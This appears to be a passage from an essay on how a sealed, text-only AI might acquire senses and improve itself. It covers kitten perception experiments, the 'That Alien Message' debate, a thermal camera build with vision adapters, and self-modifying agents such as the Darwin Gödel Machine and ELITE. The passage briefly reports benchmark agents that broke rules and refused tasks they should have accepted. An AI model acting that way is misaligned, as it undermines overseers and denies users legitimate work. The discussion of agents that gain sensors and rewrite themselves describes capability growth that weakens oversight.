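Held had studied the importance of action almost fifty years earlier. In a 1963 experiment with Alan Hein, which *Space as an Invention of Active Agents* cites as biological support, pairs of kittens spent three hours a day in a kind of carousel and the rest of their time in the dark. One kitten walked, and its movements carried the other round in a basket. Both saw much the same scenes, but only the walker could connect what it saw with what it did. The walkers learned to avoid a steep drop and to put out their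 paws as a surface approached. The passengers did neither until they had spent time moving freely in the light. *Space as an Invention of Active Agents* also cites a 1970 study showing that the surroundings matter. Kittens that had seen only vertical stripes could not see horizontal objects move.

### A system that can only watch

A system that cannot act can still carry out the early part of Pierce and Kuipers's method. In most pictures, neighbouring points are alike, so if a picture arrives as one long row of numbers, the system can try every possible width and keep the one that makes each number most like the number below it. Science News gives the example of the message astronomers sent from the Arecibo radio telescope in 1974. Its 1,679 bits form a picture 23 points wide and 73 tall, and look random at other widths. The astronomers chose 23 and 73 because both are prime, so the bits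 can form only two rectangles, apart from a single row or column.

Finding structure of this kind does not reveal what a signal measures. In an argument on the online forum LessWrong, one sceptic gave the example of a megabyte of readings from a piece of machinery. An ordinary compression program makes the file much smaller, which shows that it contains regularities. One could discover that a new record begins every 20 bytes and that a certain four-byte number changes slowly, but this would not reveal whether the number was a temperature or a fuel level. Someone who could turn up the heating could find out within a minute by checking whether the number rose.

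The sceptic also pointed out that most real images and videos are not plain grids of numbers. Compression removes the repetition that a decoder would look for, video formats often store only the difference between one frame and the next, and good encryption makes the data look like noise to anyone without the key. The other side replied that engineers normally feed images to an AI as plain grids, since compressed files would make learning harder. That is reasonable for an AI whose builders want it to see. A system that finds a signal in its hardware by chance has no such help, but physical influences such as heat and vibration are not compressed either.

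### Three frames of a falling apple

In *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky made the best-known claim about what a system could achieve by watching. He wrote that a superintelligence connected to a webcam "would invent General Relativity as a hypothesis" by the third frame of a falling apple. He added that it might not be the leading hypothesis, but the system would be considering it directly. The system might even guess it from one frame showing a bent blade of grass, he wrote.

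In a long reply, a computational physicist who writes as titotal accepts that the system would learn a lot from the first few frames. If the apple turned slightly between two frames, points near its centre would shift further than points at its edge, and patches would vanish on one side and appear on the other. The system could infer from this that it was looking at a solid three-dimensional object. A third frame could reveal that the apple was speeding up. After that, each new frame would mostly repeat information the system already had.

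In three frames shot at 30 frames a second, an apple in free fall travels about 1.1 centimetres further in the second interval than in the first, a difference a webcam can detect. But any three positions are consistent with constant acceleration, so the system would need a fourth frame to test whether the acceleration was constant.

Titotal's main objection is that the video contains no evidence that masses attract each other. Two apples dropped side by side fall at the same rate and do not visibly approach each other. If each weighs 100 grams and they are half a metre apart, the attraction between them is about 2.7 trillionths of a newton. In ten seconds, with nothing else acting on them, each would move about a billionth of a metre (titotal gives a tenth of that because of an arithmetic error). Titotal estimates that a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with 0.02 newtons, over seven billion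 times the force of that attraction. The physicist Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory in the 1790s, but he needed balls of about 160 kilograms, a very delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

A system that saw only the apple would have simpler explanations than Newton's. The ground might pull on everything with a constant force, or the camera might be in an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apple. The system also could not find out that gravity weakens with the square of distance, because gravity is only about 0.00003% stronger at the ground than a metre above it, which changes the apple's position by less than a thousandth of a millimetre. General relativity is even harder to detect. Astronomers confirmed it using Mercury's orbit and the bending of starlight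 by 1.75 arcseconds as it passes the Sun.

Titotal adds that the post's two pictures, of an apple and some grass, were computer graphics made by programs that contained neither Newton's law of gravity nor Einstein's. A system with no other information could not rule out that the apple in its own data was made the same way.

Several people on LessWrong defended at least part of Yudkowsky's claim. One argued that general relativity seems complicated only because humans find curved geometry difficult, and that a superintelligence that had already explored that mathematics might find Einstein's equations about as simple as Newton's. Titotal had said that anyone programming a falling apple would choose the simpler Newtonian law, or just a constant acceleration. The same commenter replied that a law can be simple to state but slow to compute, and that a system looking for the truth should care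 about how simple the law is to state. Another commenter estimated that the laws of physics would fit into less than a kilobyte, so the megabytes in a few frames ought to be plenty to identify them.

The last argument leaves out how the laws connect to the pixels. A full explanation of the video has to include the laws and also specify that there is a planet, that apples grow on it, and that a camera with certain filters is pointing at one of them. One commenter called these connecting statements "bridge rules" and argued that they would take far more bits than the laws. If the system prefers the shortest total description, as in Solomonoff's weighting, it may choose a clumsier law with shorter bridge rules. For example, "a red disc moves down the grid, faster and faster" is poor physics, but it accounts for much of what the pixels show without having to specify a planet or a camera.

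The commenter who had mentioned the kilobyte replied that the bridge rules might still fit into a megabyte. Three uncompressed frames at 1,280 by 720 pixels contain more than that, about 8.3 megabytes. But much of this data is camera noise and the texture of the apple's skin, and successive frames are nearly identical. Titotal had already made a similar point with a 400-megapixel photograph taken with the lens cap on. The number of bits in a signal limits what a system can learn from it, but most of those bits may be irrelevant to the question.

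If Yudkowsky meant that the system would have good reason to believe in general relativity, titotal is right and the claim is false. If he meant only that general relativity would be somewhere on the system's list of hypotheses, the claim may be true, but it has little to do with the webcam, because a system with enough mathematics could write down Einstein's equations before anyone switched the camera on, as a sealed system could. For the webcam to matter, the footage of the apple would have to make general relativity more plausible, and three frames contain almost no evidence that would do so.

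### Decoding contests

In 2016 the astronomer René Heller published a message in binary and invited people to decode it as if it had come from another civilisation. According to the Planetary Habitability Laboratory (2016), successful solvers would be able to say how tall the senders were, how long they lived and how old their star system was. One person in the forum thread *René Heller's SETI Decrypt Challenge* solved it in a few hours, but had a lot of practice with binary numbers. The challenge also tested whether people could decode a message that was meant to be understood, so it is a poor test of whether they could interpret a stray signal.

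The argument over *That Alien Message* prompted a member of LessWrong to set a harder test in 2022. They posted a file with no explanation except a story about a suspicious email from a friend at NASA, and gave readers two weeks to find the process that had generated the file. Readers were allowed to work together, and they solved it in two days.

The file turned out to hold 2,095 numbers. It began with 1.3, 2.1 and −0.5, and the program worked along the list, adding new numbers at the end. If neither of the next two numbers, x and y, was larger than 2 in size, it added three:

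xy + 1, x − y, y − x

Otherwise it added half of x and moved on by one place. Under this rule, the second and third new numbers are always negatives of each other, and readers soon noticed that such pairs kept appearing. Others plotted the numbers and found that they depended on much earlier ones. The winning solver saw that some numbers were exactly half of an earlier number, worked out the rest of the rule, and wrote a short program that reproduced the file exactly.

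Many participants complained that the encoding was too easy. The organiser had stored the numbers as double-precision floating point, the standard computer format for decimals, so anyone who tried the obvious formats would soon find it. The organiser replied that NASA might have stored the measurements that way, but still regretted the choice, partly because the story about aliens had led people to dismiss the right answer. A second weakness was that the file recorded every step of the process, whereas a real sensor gives only a few measurements of a much larger system.

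The organiser reasonably counted the result as a point in favour of intelligence, since humans working together found an exact rule in an unexplained file much faster than its author expected. But they used the same kinds of computers and number formats as the author, and they knew that a short program had produced the file. The rule was also purely mathematical. The numbers did not describe anything, so the solvers never had to connect them to a world, which is the hardest part of the apple problem.

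The organiser soon posted a much harder puzzle, *Challenge*. Its program was about as short as the first puzzle's and used only basic operations on whole numbers, but it took nearly ten minutes to run. In the first puzzle, each number was a simple function of two earlier ones, so a reader could find the rule piece by piece. The second couldn't be worked out that way, and the organiser admitted expecting nobody to solve it. Some readers also found it too soon for another puzzle after the effort they had put into the first, and the organiser considered withdrawing it and reposting it later. One commenter suggested storing an ordinary picture in an invented format, which would be closer to the problem a new sensor poses.

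The two puzzles show that a short explanation can be very hard to find. A system that could run every short program would solve both. But if each guess at the second puzzle took ten minutes to test on a computer like the organiser's, a system with one such computer could test only 144 guesses a day. A superintelligence would have faster computers and make better guesses, but it would still benefit from being able to interfere with whatever produced the signal, because that can break one large problem into several small ones.

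### How far ahead a system can predict

A system without another sense has to judge its interpretation largely by whether it predicts the next readings. Some signals limit this test however intelligent the system is. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, written for the research group AI Impacts, explain the limit with chaotic systems, in which small errors grow exponentially. If an error starts at size ε and grows at rate λ, it reaches a size Δ that makes the prediction useless after a time

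T = (1/λ) · ln(Δ/ε)

Better measurement extends a forecast only a little, because the forecast's length grows with the logarithm of the precision. If the error doubles every day, an instrument 1,000 times more precise extends the forecast by about ten days, and a second 1,000-fold improvement adds only ten more. Quantum effects leave some uncertainty in every measurement, so perfect precision is impossible. Heninger and Johnson report that detailed weather simulations become worse than historical averages after about ten days.

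Chaos interferes more with using a new sense for long-range planning than with acquiring the sense. Nobody could predict the signal from a microphone in a gale a minute ahead, but a correct interpretation would still predict the next few milliseconds. It would also predict averages, such as how much of the sound is at each pitch, although Heninger and Johnson note that in some chaotic systems even the averages drift unpredictably. A system that expected perfect prediction might reject a correct interpretation of the wind, or keep adding complications to explain gusts it could never have predicted.

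## Designing a sense organ and its processing on purpose

A text-only system that chooses its own sensor has a much easier task than one that finds an unexplained signal in its hardware, because it knows beforehand what the readings will measure. It has to choose a quantity to measure and a transducer (the component that turns that quantity into an electrical signal), get the instrument built, calibrate it, and train the processing that interprets the readings. A thermal camera is a good example to follow through these steps because it detects something people can't see and is an ordinary product that the system could order.

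### Choosing a quantity and a transducer

The choice of quantity depends on what the system needs to find out. For locating people in a dark building, radiated heat is a better choice than visible light, sound or carbon dioxide. An ordinary camera would need a lamp, a microphone would miss anyone who kept quiet, and a carbon dioxide sensor would respond slowly. The radiation from a surface rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so skin at 33°C gives off about (306/293)⁴ = 1.19 times as much as a wall at 20°C, a difference that is easy to detect.

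Skin radiates most strongly at a wavelength of about 9.5 micrometres, some 17 times that of green light. The silicon chip in an ordinary camera does not respond to this radiation, so thermal cameras use a microbolometer, a grid of tiny plates whose electrical resistance changes as they warm. Ordinary glass blocks the radiation, so the lens is usually germanium. The system can then calculate how fine the grid needs to be. With 160 plates across a view of 57 degrees, each plate covers about 3 centimetres at a distance of 5 metres. A face would be about five plates wide, which is enough to find a person but not to recognise one.

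All of this is in textbooks and catalogues, and a language model could work through it in minutes without outside help. Designing a part that nobody sells is harder. *OPTIAGENT* (2026), which describes an AI agent for optics, reports that ChatGPT could answer optics questions but failed at specific design tasks because the lenses it designed were impractical to use or manufacture.

### Instruments designed by computer

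Lens designers choose the curvature, thickness, spacing and glass of each element, then trace simulated rays of light to see how closely they meet at a point. *LensDesigner* (2026) describes an agent that gives a language model the tools for this work. It looks up a similar lens in a library of 180,000 designs, scales it to the required focal length, and adjusts surfaces or splits one element into two. A ray-tracing program checks the results. The agent records which changes helped so that it can reuse them.

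The researchers set 120 design tasks and counted a design as a success if its blur fell below a target that depended on the task's difficulty. With the language model Gemini 3.0 Flash, the agent succeeded on 87.5% of the easy tasks and 80% of the hard ones. Without the agent's tools, the same model succeeded on 37.5% and 26.7%. The agent took tens of seconds per lens, while conventional optimisation usually takes hours. However, the agent depended on the library, which had already taken about 2,000 hours of computing on graphics processors (GPUs) to generate. In a separate test with an older model, removing the library cut the success rate on easy tasks from 91.7% to 25%. The agent also handles only spherical lenses.

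Computers have also produced designs unlike any that people have made. Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023), in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, searched for better ways to detect gravitational waves, which are tiny ripples in space from events such as colliding black holes. The existing LIGO detectors send laser light along two 4-kilometre arms and compare the light that returns. One laser, two light detectors and four mirrors or beamsplitters allow about 3,000 layouts. Ten optical elements allow more than 100 million, and each element has adjustable settings.

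A program can't try every layout, so the researchers built a template that contains many of them. It is a grid of cells, each with a beamsplitter surrounded by four mirrors. Making a mirror perfectly transparent has the same effect as removing it, so the program can move from one layout to another by gradually changing numbers such as a mirror's transparency. A three-by-three grid has up to 187 of these numbers. The search program, Urania, ran 1,000 optimisations at once, favoured the better designs as starting points, and removed parts that made no difference.

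Urania found 50 designs that outperformed Voyager, a planned successor to the present LIGO detectors, even after the researchers readjusted Voyager for each range of frequencies. The best design for merging neutron stars was up to 5.3 times as sensitive, and 4.1 times on average. A detector that is 4.1 times as sensitive can pick up the same event 4.1 times as far away, so it covers about 4.1³ = 69 times the volume and should detect about 69 times as many events. Sensitivity to supernovae improved by up to 4 times but only 1.6 times on average, and that average gain would raise the detection rate by a factor of 3.8.

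The search used about 1.5 million processor-hours, or roughly two months on 1,000 processors. It also relied on physicists, who chose the targets, wrote the simulator and set limits on laser power and mirror quality so that the designs would be feasible. When they checked a design at fewer than 100 frequencies, the search often produced what they call "pathological solutions". The physicists then had to work out why the successful designs worked. One common trick was to feed laser light into the arms from their far ends, which let a design use two 36-watt lasers instead of Voyager's single 152-watt one.

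Krenn and colleagues provide good evidence that computation can improve on expert designs when the physics is well understood. A text-only superintelligence could probably write the template and the search program on its own. But nobody has built the 50 detectors. Their performance, like that of the agent's lenses, is a prediction from a simulator, which may leave out something important, as the simulation of Layzell's oscillators did.

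### Building and calibrating the instrument

To get a thermal camera, the system needs a way to order it, money to pay for it, and a person or robot to plug it in. A finished camera would arrive within days. A custom lens for a standard sensor would probably take several weeks. A new microbolometer chip would take many months, because making one requires a long series of factory processes and the first batch may not work. A system that can use existing products would therefore get a working sensor much sooner than one that needs something new.

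Calibration is necessary because no two plates in the sensor respond exactly alike. The usual method is to point the camera at two surfaces of known temperature. Suppose one plate reads 7,000 for a surface at 20°C and 7,800 for one at 40°C. Its reading rises by about 40 per degree, so a later reading of 7,600 means about 35°C. Over a small range, the relationship is close enough to a straight line for this method to work. Repeating the calculation for every plate removes the fixed pattern that would otherwise cover the picture.

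A system without senses has no thermometer to measure the two surfaces. But it knows from reading that melting ice is at 0°C, so it can ask someone to point the camera at a bowl of melting ice and check the result. Knowledge from books can therefore replace a second sense in testing a new one, though the system still has to trust that the person pointed the camera at the ice.

### How much of vision a system can learn from text

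After calibration, the camera produces a grid of temperatures, which still has to be processed to find the people in it. In *A Vision Check-up for Language Models*, Sharma, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models could supply some of this processing from text. They asked text-only models, including GPT-3.5 and a version of GPT-4 without image input, to write programs that drew shapes, objects and whole scenes. The programs produced about 80,000 pictures, which the researchers blended in groups of six to make 1.3 million.

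The researchers then trained a vision network on the pictures alone, using contrastive learning. This method needs no labels and trains a network to give similar outputs for two altered copies of one picture and different outputs for different pictures. To test the network, they froze it and trained one simple final layer to sort real photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, into 1,000 categories.

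| Pictures used to train the network | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (random parameters) | 4.36% |
| Drawings by language models | 36.16% |
| Textured patterns from other programs | 44.83% |
| Drawings and textured patterns | 46.03% |
| Real photographs of places | 55.59% |

The network clearly learned something about real photographs from the drawings, but it learned more from abstract textured patterns, and adding the drawings to those patterns gained only 1.2 points. Sharma and colleagues think the drawings did worse because most of them lacked texture. The experiment shows that a system could do much of the preparation for recognising photographs before it had a camera. It doesn't show that a system could recognise them without ever receiving any, because the network's final layer also learned from labelled photographs.

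The same language models were poor at reading drawings. Given the code for a person's drawing of an object and five possible descriptions, GPT-4 picked the right one 23.4% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. Models have since become much better at drawing without looking. *How Far Can Coding Agents Go in Visual Generation?* (Zhou, Ban and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-6 Astra's drawings met 83% of the requirements on a checklist when it could not see its work and 85.6% when it could. But GPT-6 Astra can take images as input, so its skill did not necessarily come from text.

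Text seems to help more with reasoning about pictures than with seeing what is in them. In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained language models on different mixtures of text. They then gave each model the same visual training and an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into lists of numbers. In a search for the best mixture, average scores on 16 visual tests ranged from 30.7% to 32.7%. The best mixture contained about 60% reasoning text, such as code, mathematics and science, and only 15% text about how things look.

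They also removed some of the visual training. Without examples of perception, the models became much worse at reading text and charts in images. Removing examples of visual reasoning did less damage. Han and colleagues conclude that visual reasoning comes mainly from language, while perception depends more on the encoder and on training with images. This suggests that a text-only system given a thermal camera would already know that a warm patch on an empty chair may mean someone has just left, but would still have to learn to find the patch.

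A follow-up from researchers at Meta and Oxford, *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), kept the amount of image data fixed and increased the amount of text. Scores rose in every group of visual tests. But models that received images late in training tended to rely on language patterns instead of details in the image, which the researchers call "vision laziness". A text-only system that adds a camera is an extreme case of receiving images late, since all its language training comes first. It could test for the problem by comparing its answers with and without the camera's pictures.

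A network trained on text can even be a useful starting point for one that processes images directly. Luo and Shen (2026), in *Language-Pretraining-Induced Bias*, replaced a language model's input layer with one that accepts pieces of an image, then trained the whole model on photographs. For a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, starting from the text-trained parameters instead of random ones raised accuracy on ImageNet from 64% to 67.7%. On the much smaller CIFAR-100 dataset, accuracy rose from 49.3% to 64.7%. The larger gain on the smaller dataset would be useful for thermal images, because far fewer of them are labeled than photographs.

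Some of this benefit does not depend on knowledge of the world. In *Can You Learn to See Without Images?*, Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a vision network to fill in missing brackets in long strings of nested brackets before training it on photographs. The exercise used only 1% of the training budget but raised the network's later accuracy on ImageNet from 77.5% to 79.2%. They estimate that it could replace 28% of the photographs. A sealed system could use such an exercise, like the self-play that Cowsik and colleagues studied, to prepare for a sense it did not yet have.

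### Attaching a sense to an existing model

Engineers usually build a vision system by connecting an image encoder that already works to a language model through a small network called a projector. The encoder turns a picture into a few hundred lists of numbers, the projector converts these into the form the language model receives words in, and the language model processes them along with a question about the picture. Training adjusts the projector, and sometimes the language model, until the answers are right.

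Early systems of this kind took little computing to train but performed poorly. BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4, both from 2023, scored 34% and 27.6% on MMMU, a test of university-level questions about images. Another 2023 design, LLaVA-1.5, is still commonly used. *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports its training times on eight A100 GPUs. Training the projector took less than an hour for a language model with 1.4 billion parameters and less than four hours for one with 7 billion. Adjusting the projector and the language model together then took between two and ten hours, depending on the model.

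Hugging Face's *nanoVLM 222M*, a vision-language model with 222 million parameters and about 750 lines of code, trained for about six hours on one H100 GPU. It scored 35.3% on a multiple-choice vision test where guessing would score about 25%. Training a more capable model takes much more computation. *LinMU* (2026) reports that NVILA took 208 GPU-days on H100s, or 26 days on eight of them, even though its makers started with an existing encoder and language model.

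The same method works for senses other than ordinary sight. In *Projector Is All You Train*, Iskandar, Selvan and Victoroff (2026) added point clouds, which describe an object by the positions and colours of 8,192 points on its surface. They trained only the projector, for 16 hours on one A100. With a text-only Llama model of 8 billion parameters, their system correctly named 62% of objects in one test, compared with 57.7% for an earlier, larger system. Leaving the language model unchanged made training about twice as fast and avoided damaging the model's other abilities.

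In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) showed that a very large text-only model can gain sight in this way too. They connected an existing encoder to GLM-5.2, which has 743 billion parameters, through a projector with only 50 million. On MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU, GLM-5.2's score rose from 42.3% without the pictures to 56.8% with them. On questions from the original MMMU, it scored 63.6% without pictures, far more than BLIP-2 scored with them. High scores on such tests can therefore be weak evidence of how well a model sees.

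How much the new sense helped depended on the task. Pictures raised GLM-5.2's accuracy by 24 points on questions about the relative positions of objects, but by only 1.8 points on tasks that required comparing several images. Its training had included only single images. Pictures lowered its score by 14 points when it had to judge which of two surfaces was darker, regardless of lighting. But some weaknesses were easy to repair. After further training on 1,000 examples, it matched points between two pictures correctly 56% of the time, up from 26%.

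Lee and colleagues also looked for where perception happened. When the system processed a picture of a dog on grass, the parts showing the dog already carried information about "dog" by the 12th of the language model's 78 layers. A simple test of the projector's output could separate an object from its background almost perfectly, and the language model's layers added very little. The encoder and projector did most of the perceptual processing, and GLM-5.2 mainly translated the result into words.

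These short training times leave out most of the work of learning to see, because the encoder had already learned from a huge number of images. Models that could already see also wrote the questions and answers for GLM-5.2's training and checked the solutions. For a thermal camera, the system could reuse an encoder trained on photographs, since a thermal picture looks much like a grey photograph with unusual shading. A sensor for something like magnetic fields or smell might have no suitable encoder. The system would then need to collect a lot of data from the sensor and train its own encoder, which could take far longer than attaching an existing one.

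### Whether an AI agent could do the training alone

In most of these experiments, people chose the data, set up the training and noticed when something went wrong. Current agents can do much of this work, but not reliably. *MLOps-Bench* (2026) tested them on machine-learning tasks from real software projects, such as preparing data, training models and monitoring them in use. The best agent passed 68.7% of the individual tests but completed only 31.2% of the tasks, often because its solution looked reasonable but missed an important requirement.

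*1GC-7RC* (2026) is closer to the problem of building a sense. It tests agents on training models from scratch, including vision models, on one graphics card within a time limit. The agent chooses the model's design, writes the training program and adjusts the settings, while a fixed program handles the data and scoring. Agents using proprietary models did better than those using open ones. Some agents broke the rules, and some refused tasks they should have accepted.

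Attaching a borrowed encoder should be easier than most of the tasks in *MLOps-Bench*, because the recipes are public and the code is short. The greater risk is a mistake that produces no error message. If a program swaps the rows and columns of a thermal picture, training may still run and the scores may still rise. A person would notice the sideways pictures at once, but a system that has never seen anything would have to devise a test, such as asking someone to walk from left to right and checking that the warm patch moves the same way.

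A superintelligence would make fewer of these mistakes than present agents and would be better at thinking of tests. It could also prepare more thoroughly by writing programs that draw thermal pictures of rooms and people, as Sharma's language models did for ordinary scenes, and practising on them while it waited for delivery. Thermal pictures contain less fine texture than photographs, so the drawings might be more useful here than in Sharma's experiment, which didn't try thermal pictures.

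### How long a thermal camera would take

The following estimates are rough. The training times are similar to those of Iskandar and colleagues and Hugging Face, and the design times allow for many attempts with a tool like *LensDesigner*. The other estimates assume ordinary delivery and manufacturing, a helpful person on site, and permission to spend money.

| Step | Buying a finished camera | Making a new sensor chip and lens | Depends mainly on |
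|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the quantity and transducer | Minutes | Hours | Computation |
| Design the parts | None | Days to weeks | Computation |
| Manufacture and deliver | 2 to 7 days | 6 to 18 months | Factories, couriers and people |
| Connect and calibrate | A few hours | 1 to 2 weeks | People and reference objects |
| Collect pictures for training | 1 to 3 days | 1 to 4 weeks | People, and events in front of the camera |
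| Train and test the processing | About 1 day | Days to weeks | Computation |

The system could have a working sense within about one or two weeks if it bought the camera, or perhaps seven months to two years if it needed a new chip. Training on public collections of thermal pictures before delivery would shorten the wait, because the system would then need only a few pictures from its own camera. Without human help, it might never finish, unless it controlled a robot or the camera was already connected to its computer.

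Greater intelligence would help most by avoiding failed designs, since each new batch of chips could take months. Faster computation would help much less. If buying and setting up a camera took seven days, including one day of computation, a system that computed 100 times faster would still need just over six days.

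## How a system modifies itself and where it stalls

Adding a camera improves a system once. To get from human level to superintelligence, a system would need a long series of improvements, with each version helping to make the next. The basic loop has five steps:

1. The system proposes a change to itself.
2. It makes a copy and applies the change to the copy.
3. It tests the copy, usually on problems with known answers.
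4. It keeps the copy if the results are good enough and otherwise discards it.
5. The changed system starts again at step 1.

The last step makes the loop recursive. If the original system kept making all the proposals, the copies could get better at their tasks without the proposals improving. Step 4 is harder than it looks, because a change can raise a test score now and cause trouble several rounds later. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) therefore recommends testing on problems the system has not practised on and keeping old versions to go back to.

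### What a system can change

Today's AI agents consist of a language model and an ordinary program that gives the model instructions, tools and a memory. An agent could change this program, the model's parameters, its training method, its architecture (how its parts connect) or the hardware. The first two durations below come from experiments described later in this section, and the others are rough estimates.

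| Layer | Example of a change | Time for one cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Surrounding code | A better tool for editing files | Half an hour to several hours |
| Parameters | Further training on new examples | Under a minute for a small update, days for a large one |
| Training method | A different way of choosing training data | Days on a small model, months at full size |
| Architecture | A new way for the model to use earlier text | Days on a small model, months at full size |
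| Hardware | A new processor | One to three years |

An agent can test a new editing tool in an hour, but fully testing a new architecture requires training a large model that uses it. Researchers normally start with small models to save time, although some ideas that help small models don't help large ones.

### Weak and strong self-improvement

Yudkowsky divides a self-improving process into an improver and the content it works on. In weak self-improvement, the improver stays roughly the same while the content grows. In his main example, human culture, brains have hardly changed in 50,000 years, but knowledge has accumulated faster and faster because each discovery makes others easier. In strong self-improvement, changes to the content also make the improver more intelligent.

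He concluded that the growth of culture is a poor guide to the growth of a self-improving AI, because culture had a capable improver from the start, while an AI's improver would be weak at first. The AI's progress might therefore be slower than exponential at first, and might later be faster.

Yudkowsky described the path to strong self-improvement on several scales. Three of them have four stages each, and an AI can be at different stages on those three.

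| Stage | Understanding of code | Self-improvement | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rewrites code without changing the method behind it | Applies fixed routines until they run out | Programmers, with the AI as an ordinary tool |
| 2 | Replaces one method with another that serves the same simple purpose | Finds a few more gains at exponentially rising cost | Programmers, though the AI improves a few parts |
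| 3 | Can invent new methods and test them by simple measures | Always finds small gains, but only programmers open up new kinds | Programmers supply nearly all the creativity, and the AI does much of the work |
| 4 | Can relate the idea of intelligence to its own code and add to it | Sometimes opens up new kinds of gain itself | Both make the same kinds of change, but programmers are better at it |

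The list stops before the AI overtakes its programmers. Beyond that, Yudkowsky expected a point of open-ended self-improvement, where each round of changes reveals enough new ones for the next round to proceed without human help. He wrote that nobody knew where this point was or how fast progress would be after it. Language models now invent and test new algorithms, which puts them at stage 3 or higher for understanding code. The agents described below seem to be at stage 3 for self-improvement, because they still depend on people to train the models inside them.

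### A sense for code

Yudkowsky thought an AI might become better than humans at programming before it matched them in general, because humans are so badly equipped to program. He compared a human programmer to a painter with no visual cortex who paints a picture one pixel at a time. People recognize a chair at a glance but have to work out what a page of code does. His remedy was the module for perceiving code that he had imagined in 2000. The 2002 paper calls it a "codic modality" and extends it to everything from a simple teaching language to the machine code of the AI's own hardware.

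*Sensory modality for code* considers a process that would take in raw code and describe what each part does, leaving out how someone happened to write it. It might replace a group of lines with a box labelled with its function and connections, then combine several boxes into a larger one. The paper does not resolve how a program would find the right labels, but it suggests judging success by whether the AI can rewrite the original code from the description alone.

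Language models trained on code often pass an everyday version of this test by explaining what a function does and then writing a new one from the explanation. In 2024 Charles Jin and Martin Rinard also found some evidence inside a model. They trained a small language model on programs that steer a robot around a grid. The training data showed the grid before and after each program ran, but never in between. A probe could still read the intermediate states from the model's internal activity, so the model had learned something about what the code does as well as how it looks.

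That skill can be fragile. In 2023 Antonio Valerio Miceli-Barone and colleagues swapped the names of two standard Python functions at the start of a program and asked language models to continue it. The models tended to use the names in their usual sense, and some larger models were more confident in the wrong answer. Models have improved a great deal since, and they now seem to have something like a sense for code. But most of a language model's ability lies in billions of parameters that no programmer wrote, and knowing how to read Python is not enough to understand what they do.

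### EURISKO and the Gödel machine

Doug Lenat attempted strong self-improvement long before language models were available. His program AM, from the 1970s, explored elementary mathematics using rules of thumb such as "look at extreme cases". It rediscovered prime numbers, but made fewer useful discoveries as it moved away from the subjects its rules suited. In its successor, EURISKO, the rules were themselves data that other rules could change. EURISKO designed fleets for a space-battle game and won the American championship in 1981, and again in 1982 under new rules. Lenat went through its results each morning and picked out the promising ones, and he gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win.

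Yudkowsky calls Lenat's results controversial and possibly "mildly exaggerated", but regrets that almost nobody reused the method. He guesses this was because the source code was not public and the program was too complicated to rebuild in an afternoon.

EURISKO judged a change by how well it had worked. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a system that would make only changes it could prove beneficial. His Gödel machine begins with a program for acting in the world, a program that searches for proofs, and axioms that describe its hardware, code, surroundings and goal. It rewrites itself when it has proved that

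E[U | change now] > E[U | keep searching]

where U is the total reward it will collect in the future and E means the expected value. Continuing to search might turn up something better, and the right-hand side already allows for that. The machine therefore accepts a change only if it is worth making now. It may rewrite any part of itself, including the proof searcher.

The Gödel machine is an elegant definition of safe progress towards a goal, but nobody has built a practical one. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) explains the difficulty with an agent that writes software. An extra tool for running tests may help in the setup it was designed for but confuse the agent in another. To prove that the tool would help on balance, the agent would need a mathematical account of how its language model behaves on every kind of task.

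### Agents that rewrite their own code

Zhang, Hu and colleagues replaced proof with testing. Their Darwin Gödel Machine started with one simple coding agent, built on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and kept an archive of every working version. To choose which agent to modify next, it gave each one the weight

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

where a is the fraction of test problems the agent solved and n is the number of working offspring it already had. An agent that solved 50% of the problems and had nine offspring got a weight of 0.05, about the same as an untried agent that solved 20%. This gave weaker agents a chance to lead somewhere useful.

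A second language model then read a record of one of the chosen agent's failures and suggested a general improvement, which the agent made to its own code. The new version had to pass a test of ten problems before being tested on 50 more. If it could still edit code, it joined the archive.

After 80 rounds, the share of problems solved had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software faults, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents had learned to edit single lines instead of replacing whole files, and to make several attempts and choose the best. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000. When the original agent made all the changes, progress slowed much sooner, which suggests that the later agents were better at improving themselves. Two of the best agent's ancestors had scored worse than their parents,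 so a search that kept only improvements would have missed it.

Researchers have since changed most parts of this method. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent by how well its descendants perform. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) bases each change on a comparison of several agents' attempts at the same task, whereas earlier systems used a single attempt by one agent.

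Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) went furthest in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* by removing the test problems from the loop. Their system, ELITE, makes seven separate changes to the same agent. It checks which of the resulting versions run, reads the code of all those that do, and writes a new version that combines their compatible ideas. The researchers compared ELITE with the two earlier systems, using the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash throughout. The scores are percentages of problems solved.

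| System | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0 | 64.0 | 64.0 | | |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7 | 63.3 | 62.7 | 43 hours | $45 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3 | 65.3 | 64.7 | 16 hours | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6 | 73.3 | 69.3 | 5 hours | $8 |

A run of the Darwin Gödel Machine cost $45, compared with $22,000 a year and a half earlier, but the later run was smaller and used a much cheaper model. ELITE completed ten rounds in five hours, or about half an hour each.

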